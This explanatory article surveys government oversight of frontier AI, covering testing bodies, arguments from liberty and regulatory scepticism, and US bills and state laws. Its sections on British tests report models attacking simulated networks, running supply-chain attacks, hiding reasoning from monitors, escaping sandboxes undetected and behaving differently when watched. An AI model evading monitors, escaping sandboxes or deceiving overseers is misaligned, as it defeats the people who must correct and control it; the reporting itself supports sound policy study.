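# State oversight of AI development: the case for it, the objections from economic liberty and regulatory scepticism, and the politics

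## What state oversight of AI development means and how it became a political question

State oversight of AI development, or state supervision, is any legal power of a government to inspect, set conditions on, delay or stop the development or release of AI models. The dispute over it mostly concerns a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable systems. Supporters of supervision fear that these systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or could escape their operators' control, and they do not want the public to rely on the companies to judge the danger. Opponents reply that supervision restricts liberty and slows progress, and that governments are poorly equipped to do it. Since 2023 the United States has adopted a mild form of supervision and abolished it, and the president who abolished it has begun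 to rebuild something similar.

### Development and use

An AI developer trains a model by running a very large amount of computation over data, tests it, often uses it internally, and then releases it. The company can offer the model as a service on its own servers or release it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Oversight of development covers these stages and applies to the company that built the model, regardless of what customers later do with it.

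Rules on use apply later, to the employer who screens job applicants with AI or the hospital that reads scans with it. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump attacked Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which is mainly a rule of this kind. The law concerns how AI systems treat people, and a company could comply with it while training a model of any power. Rules on use also do not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

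President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained rules on both the development and the use of AI. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered development. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their training of powerful models, on who held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Section 4.3 covered use. For example, it asked the Treasury to publish a report on how banks should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI.

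The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced in existence. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), adopted at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, uses much the same definition, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also covers narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities. Such a definition is hard to write into law because the most advanced models change every few months. Biden's officials therefore set provisional thresholds based on computing power. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per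 second, which could reach the general threshold in about twelve days. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until they have tested it.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments have roughly seven instruments to choose from.

1. Voluntary testing: developers let a public body examine their models by agreement, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to do with the US Commerce Department in May 2026.
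2. Transparency duties: developers must publish safety plans, test results or incidents, but need nobody's permission to proceed. California and New York legislated along these lines, and Illinois modelled its own act on theirs, as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported.
3. Mandatory outside audit: an independent firm checks the developer's safety practices, which the Illinois act requires of large AI companies every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).
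4. Government testing: officials examine the model whether or not the developer agrees. Some in the White House favoured a version of this in May 2026 that would give the government first access to new models without a power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.
5. Licensing, or advance approval: a developer may not release a model, or may not train it, until an authority permits it. China's rules for public chatbots now work this way in practice.
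6. Orders to halt: an authority stops one particular training run or withdraws one particular model, say after a serious incident.
7. Prohibition: the law forbids a whole class of models, for instance all those above a set level of capability, whatever tests they might pass.

The ranking is rough, because an instrument can become stricter while keeping its name. China is the usual example, which Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). In 2022 the Chinese government required internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for generative AI services open to the public. Regulators then turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values".

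Companies also agree to voluntary testing partly under pressure. Sources at the leading companies told Axios in May 2026 that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". A company that signs an agreement for that reason is responding to the possibility that the government will gain legal powers it does not yet have.

Most of the seven are *ex ante* rules, which apply before any harm occurs. *Ex post* rules apply afterwards, chiefly through prosecution and through liability, where a court makes the developer pay for damage. An ex post rule leaves the developer free to release a model but holds the developer responsible for harm. Advance approval makes every developer wait, including those whose models would have hurt nobody. Halt orders can be either kind, depending on whether the authority acts on a test result or on an accident.

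### The two testing bodies

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", a word that AI companies normally keep for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most writing about the center predates this change and calls it CAISI.

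NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the center's official tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Nothing in this remit allows the center to block a model's release. The center is also meant to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a body that many people regard as the beginnings of a regulator.

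By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

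It also builds its own tests. It worked with the company Scale AI to produce 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dangerous. Officials can raise such a finding with a developer, but under a voluntary agreement the developer decides what to do about it.

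Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Eastern Eye recalled that critics at the time thought it might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work. The institute has since gained access to some of the most powerful models before their release. It is now part of the Cabinet Office and defines its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It does research and does not license anything. The two bodies sometimes work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published in July, covers another Chinese model.

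### Two objections that often travel together

Opponents of state supervision tend to give two reasons together, but it helps to consider them separately because different evidence bears on each.

The objection from economic liberty is that the state should not hold this power even if it would use it competently, because people should be free to build and sell things without asking permission. Its defenders call this principle permissionless innovation, meaning that the law allows new technology by default and deals with harms as they appear. They contrast it with the precautionary principle, under which a new technology is held back until someone has shown it to be safe. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, drew this contrast when it praised the administration's approach in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

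Regulatory sceptics accept, at least for argument's sake, that the state may be entitled to oversee AI development, but predict that it will do so badly. Officials may not understand the technology. They may come to serve the firms they regulate, often the largest ones, which economists call regulatory capture. Or a president may use the power for political ends.

Loesel's essay raises both the economic liberty objection and the sceptical one. The complaint about a "permission-slip" economy concerns liberty, while the forecast that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked" is scepticism about regulation. In Loesel's example of how oversight might expand, an administration first asks a developer to prove that its model will not help build cyberweapons, and a later one asks why the model disagrees with federal policy. Supporters of oversight can share this scepticism. The technology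 newsletter Platformer welcomed the return of safety testing in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, but still thought "some level of worrying" was justified about officials who might deny release to models they considered "woke".

Regulatory sceptics doubt that the state can regulate well, while defenders of economic liberty object to the state having the power at all. If a government could set up an expert, honest and quick agency, sceptics would have little reason to oppose giving it a licensing power, but defenders of economic liberty would still object. Similarly, the record of medicines or nuclear regulators should make a sceptic more or less willing to accept regulation, but it bears on the argument from liberty only where that argument also rests on consequences. Neither group objects strongly to voluntary testing, which helps explain why Loesel recommends it and why American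 policy keeps returning to it.

### From Bletchley to Mythos

Biden signed his order two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 required companies to file reports but not to get approval before a release, though later accounts sometimes make the order sound like a licensing scheme.

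Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023 that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were modest. Each would develop its own policies, allowing for "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and they encouraged but did not require developers to be open about their plans. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk.

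Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025). On 11 February Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach at a summit in Paris, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, which is the capture argument. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

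The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It aimed to remove regulation and build data centres faster, but it also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so the government kept its capacity for testing despite the change of policy. Meanwhile, several states had begun to legislate on AI themselves. The administration responded with the order of December 2025, which sought pre-emption, meaning a federal standard that would override state laws on the same matter. By the spring of 2026, its officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

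In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave access to roughly 50 organisations. When Anthropic proposed extending access to 120, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, Platformer reported. The White House also doubted that the company had enough computing power left to serve government users, but Anthropic denied that it was short of capacity. The government was divided over using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had recently declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over their military use, and some officials were working to remove them from federal agencies while others were trying to bring Mythos in. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

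By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, so Washington could not handle the matter privately with one company. That week the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting all new models before release, with a formal government review among the options. The order that Trump signed in June made pre-release review voluntary, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

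## The case for government supervision

Supporters of state supervision argue that the market for frontier models fails in ways that no developer can repair alone. They do not all put the case identically, but its parts fit together into a chain:

1. Advanced models can severely harm people who neither built them nor bought them.
2. The developer would pay for only part of that harm.
3. Competition punishes a developer that slows down to reduce the risk.
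4. Outsiders cannot see what the developer knows about its models.
5. Some of the harms are permanent.
6. A public authority therefore needs access to the models and the power to act on what it finds.

The argument applies even to developers who are not reckless, because a chief executive who worried about catastrophe as much as any critic would still have to answer to investors and keep up with rivals.

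### How the market fails

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the usual example is factory smoke. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they never dealt with the developer, and the price of a subscription does not reflect their harm. Developers will therefore release models sooner, and with fewer precautions, than they would if they bore the whole cost. The ordinary legal remedy is liability, which makes the developer pay for the damage and so gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

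Liability deters developers too weakly when the damage could exceed everything they own. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but no court can collect more than the company is worth, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If $30 billion of extra safety work would remove the risk, society would gain from it, but a company counting only its own liability would lose $20 billion by doing it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Expected liability is lower still if victims cannot always trace the damage to the model or win in court.

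The example depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of disaster. At 0.01%, the company would still bear only a tenth of the expected harm, but the part it did not bear would fall from $90 billion to $900 million. Nobody has measured the probability, and people who see AI as a normal technology would put it very low. OpenAI, in a blueprint for federal law discussed below, asks that liability rules give developers no "blanket safe harbors". That would stop legislators from reducing a developer's liability, but the developer still could not lose more than it is worth.

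Competition can also push developers to release models too early. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers. Each therefore has a reason to release early whatever the other does, and both may end up worse off than under a rule that made them wait. Developers do sometimes choose to take precautions that could set them back. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, through an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that could have blocked even internal use. Supporters of supervision answer that a company can drop such a precaution when a rival gets ahead.

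Developers also know far more than anyone else about their models. They see the unreleased versions, the failed tests and the customers' attempts at misuse, while outsiders mostly see the finished product. This makes it hard for a customer or an insurer to reward the more careful company, and hard for a legislator to know whether a new law is needed.

Permanence matters because most regulation relies on correcting mistakes. A carmaker can recall faulty cars, and an AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But the company cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or one that thieves have copied. No one could recall a virus that a model had helped someone make, either.

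### The 2023 version of the argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for supervision. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and think-tank researchers, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper starts from three technical problems and argues from them to legal measures.

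One argument for government supervision is that a developer can release a model without knowing everything it can do, which is known as the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Researchers reported this with arithmetic puzzles and questions in Farsi, though others disputed it. Users also discover capabilities after release, as when they found that models solved harder problems if told to reason step by step.

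The deployment safety problem is that safeguards are unreliable. Users find prompts that get around them, and developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, since an advertiser and a propagandist could use the same paragraph of persuasive text.

The proliferation problem arises because running a frontier model costs far less than building one, so many more people can misuse a model than could make one. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

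Each problem makes the others worse. By the time someone notices a dangerous skill, the model may already have spread to people no regulator can reach. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power supply, would miss part of the danger, because criminals and hostile governments do not submit to sector regulators. They wanted governments to help develop safety standards, obtain information about frontier development, and make developers comply. Voluntary schemes would help but would probably not be enough.

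They were more cautious about licensing than their critics sometimes suggest. They thought it "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. If models came to pose severe enough risks, they proposed requiring a licence for wide release and possibly another for development, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. They had precedents for supervising research itself. The United States requires special certificates for testing experimental aircraft, and it registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. They also worried that early rules would lock in the wrong requirements and that an agency without enough experts would be prone to regulatory capture.

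Their case for licensing was therefore conditional on evidence that did not yet exist. Much of the evidence since then comes from government testers.

### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range representing a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

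The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and its defences followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. The figures in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

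| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

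The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the results do not show that an ordinary customer could break into a real company. But a test without safeguards is the right one for judging what someone could do with stolen weights or a downloaded open-weight model of similar ability, because they could probably remove the safeguards.

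Other tests had similar results. The outside evaluator Irregular set models to find flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 39% on "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% on "easy" ones, up from 14%, though neither model solved any in the top category, "elite" (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In another set of British simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and slipped malicious code into mock open-source projects. It carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

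A day after the Zero Energy results, the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily an overseer can catch an AI system doing something it should not. Developers commonly set a second AI model to watch an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself). The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both, and blocks anything harmful. The study concluded that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

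The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported on tests in which researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got past the 6-minute level. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot detect reasoning the model never writes down. The researchers also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

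The researchers then told models to break out of a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These results are evidence of what models can do when instructed, but the study does not report how often they do such things in ordinary use.

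The monitoring results make loss of control more plausible, because a developer that cannot follow what an agent is doing may not stop it in time. They also make disclosure a weaker remedy, since a developer can disclose only what it has noticed. Government testers have the same difficulty, and the institute itself paused its riskiest cyber tests in August after agents acted against real people.

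### What the developers ask for

Two of the companies that binding rules would cover have asked for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he now wanted more regulation than he had before. In 2023 and 2024, he thought, the risks were too unclear for detailed law, and legislators would probably have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When requirements are fixed in advance, he wrote, the ones that matter little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers are left out. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping the information would show legislators what to regulate.

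Amodei believes that Mythos ended that period. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants an authority like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A government agency or an approved private body would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If they revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The law would confine this power to those four areas and protect developers against political favouritism, because Amodei does not think AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies. He expects that stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he would not legislate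 for that yet.

In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios wrote that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed something milder. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants annual outside audits and periodic technical assessments of models in internal use.

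OpenAI's main reason for supervision is that policymakers have no reliable way to measure "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI sees early signs of this and expects it to intensify competition between companies and between countries. It says that decisions about the pace of AI development "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", but its scheme lets each lab decide whether to release its own models. If an evaluation went badly and the developer released the model anyway, Congress would know about the danger but would have to pass a law to act on it. Amodei complains in his essay that this can take several years.

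Supporters of supervision rely on the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute has not asked for legal powers. In October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging during development, before release, but added that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

### Disclosure or a power to block

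The argument concludes that government needs both access to the models and the power to act, but its premises support access much more consistently. If the problem is that outsiders know too little, reporting duties, audits and government tests would address it, and a veto would add nothing. OpenAI's blueprint rests mainly on this premise, so it is consistent in proposing access without a veto.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for, and publishing the risk does not change what the company would owe. But a legislature could respond without having officials judge each model before its release. It could require particular precautions, such as better protection for model weights, or require developers to carry insurance.

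Competition between developers is a reason for a binding rule of some kind. If every developer must test its models, none falls behind competitors by testing. But a developer may still fall behind by acting on the results. Suppose two companies find the same dangerous ability in their new models, and only one holds its model back. Requiring both to publish their test results might not be enough to shame the other into waiting. An authority that could block both releases would solve the problem, at least for companies within its jurisdiction.

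The case for giving government the power to block a model depends most on the premise that some mistakes are permanent. If a mistake is reversible, officials can allow the release, monitor the model, and order its withdrawal if something goes wrong. That is a reasonable plan for many models that run on the developer's servers, though a fast cyberattack might do its damage before the order arrived. It fails for open-weight models, and for any model that could help someone start a pandemic, because officials must act before release or not at all. The risk of theft means they must act even earlier, during development. The strongest case for advance approval therefore applies to fewer models than the word "frontier" suggests.

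Even for those models, blocking is worthwhile only if the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones and the delay costs less than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, tests that caught half of the dangerous models would prevent $50 billion of expected damage at a 1% risk, but only $500 million at a 0.01% risk. Delaying a widely used model could cost more than $500 million, and false alarms would add to the cost.

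The tests also assess some risks better than others. Zero Energy showed that officials can measure hacking ability within days. It is harder to find out whether a model would escape its operators' control, especially as models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Amodei says that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks, and that severe ones may be much harder to manage because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. The best reason for a power to block is therefore the risk of pandemics and loss of control, but the public evidence for these dangers is thinner than for cyberattacks, where victims can often repair the damage.

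## What proposed and existing laws require of developers

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three proposals before it that would let the US government block a dangerous frontier model. California, New York and the European Union have passed milder laws, which mostly require developers to document how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. None requires developers to ask permission before a release.

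### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July, and Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

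All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models; the July version drew the line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Advanced models | Frontier models, including those in internal use |
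| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Approval before each release | Standards set by the government |
| Who may block release | The Commerce regulator | The Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Main sanction | Suspension of development or deployment (July version) | Refusal of approval | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties |
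| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

An independent verification organisation is a private body, approved by government, that checks whether a developer meets safety requirements. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on such bodies, so officials would mostly judge a model from tests that others have run. The SAFE draft would have officials run the tests themselves.

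FRONTIER would interfere least with what developers do. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describe the three tiers in the July version. All frontier developers would have to publish information about a new model by the time they deploy it. Large developers would also have to publish a "frontier AI framework" setting out which risks they regard as catastrophic, how they test for them, how they protect the model weights, and how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. They would have to follow their own framework, register with an under secretary of commerce, and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

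The under secretary could set minimum requirements for what a framework contained, which is different from setting a safety standard for the model. A rule might require each developer to name the point at which a model's help with biological weapons becomes unacceptable but let the developer choose that point, so two companies could comply with very different limits. The July bill also gave Commerce a stronger power to suspend a model's development or deployment, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* noted.

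The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that ran to 269 pages according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft drew heavy criticism for pre-empting state rules. The July version narrowed the pre-emption to new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill does not pre-empt stronger state laws.

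Under MONITOR, a licensing bill, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. OpenAI's June blueprint would instead let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MONITOR is closer to Amodei's aviation-style scheme, although Amodei would limit the power to block models to four kinds of danger. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does.

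### What the SAFE draft adds

The SAFE draft would apply earlier in development than the other two. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company deployed it, even to its own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them. Inspectors can count computing power, which is one such input, but a cap on it loosens as methods improve. If a developer finds a way to get the same result from half the computation, a fixed cap lets it train a model that would previously have needed twice the cap. A limit on how fast abilities grow would avoid this problem, but someone would have to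 measure those abilities on an agreed scale.

CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Neither FRONTIER nor MONITOR has an equivalent provision, and *The strongest AI bills yet* calls SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

Its liability rule would make developers answerable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An obvious case is an agent that breaks into another company's network without being told to, which Jacobs complains of in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A criminal deliberately using a model to break in seems to be a different case, since the model is then doing what its user intended. The rule would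 not solve the judgment-proof problem either, but under the draft officials could also stop the model beforehand.

The sponsors describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law and say it would include civil penalties and due process for developers. They are still asking experts to comment on the text.

Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the evaluators would begin work in December 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have no evaluators to say when to use those powers. By comparison, only eight months passed on the British cyber ranges between the first success on The Last Ones and the results from Zero Energy. The delay has a practical reason, because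 CAISI would first have to hire evaluators and write standards.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that far exceeds human abilities and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

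A developer can satisfy the other bills by showing that a model is safe enough. A prohibition would apply to any model in the forbidden class whatever its test results, so the law's effect depends mostly on how it defines that class. One reason to include precursors to superintelligence is that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late if nobody could recognise such a system until after its training. But a wide list of precursors may cover products that people already use. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

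Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. CAISI could partly achieve this through the human oversight clause in the SAFE draft, but it could also set the required level of oversight low or lower it later. A statutory ban would leave that choice with Congress.

### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

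A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopted the same casualty and damage figures.

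When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The act protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

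Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, although a report would be most useful before anyone has used the stolen copy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June federal draft did not require actual harm. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. California requires a report of such deception even if nobody gets hurt, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

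New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that replaced most of the text with rules modelled on California's. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and assigned oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

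Illinois took the same basic approach and added annual outside audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus that developers should have to publish and follow safety frameworks. One reason may be that legislators can require a framework without deciding what a safe model is.

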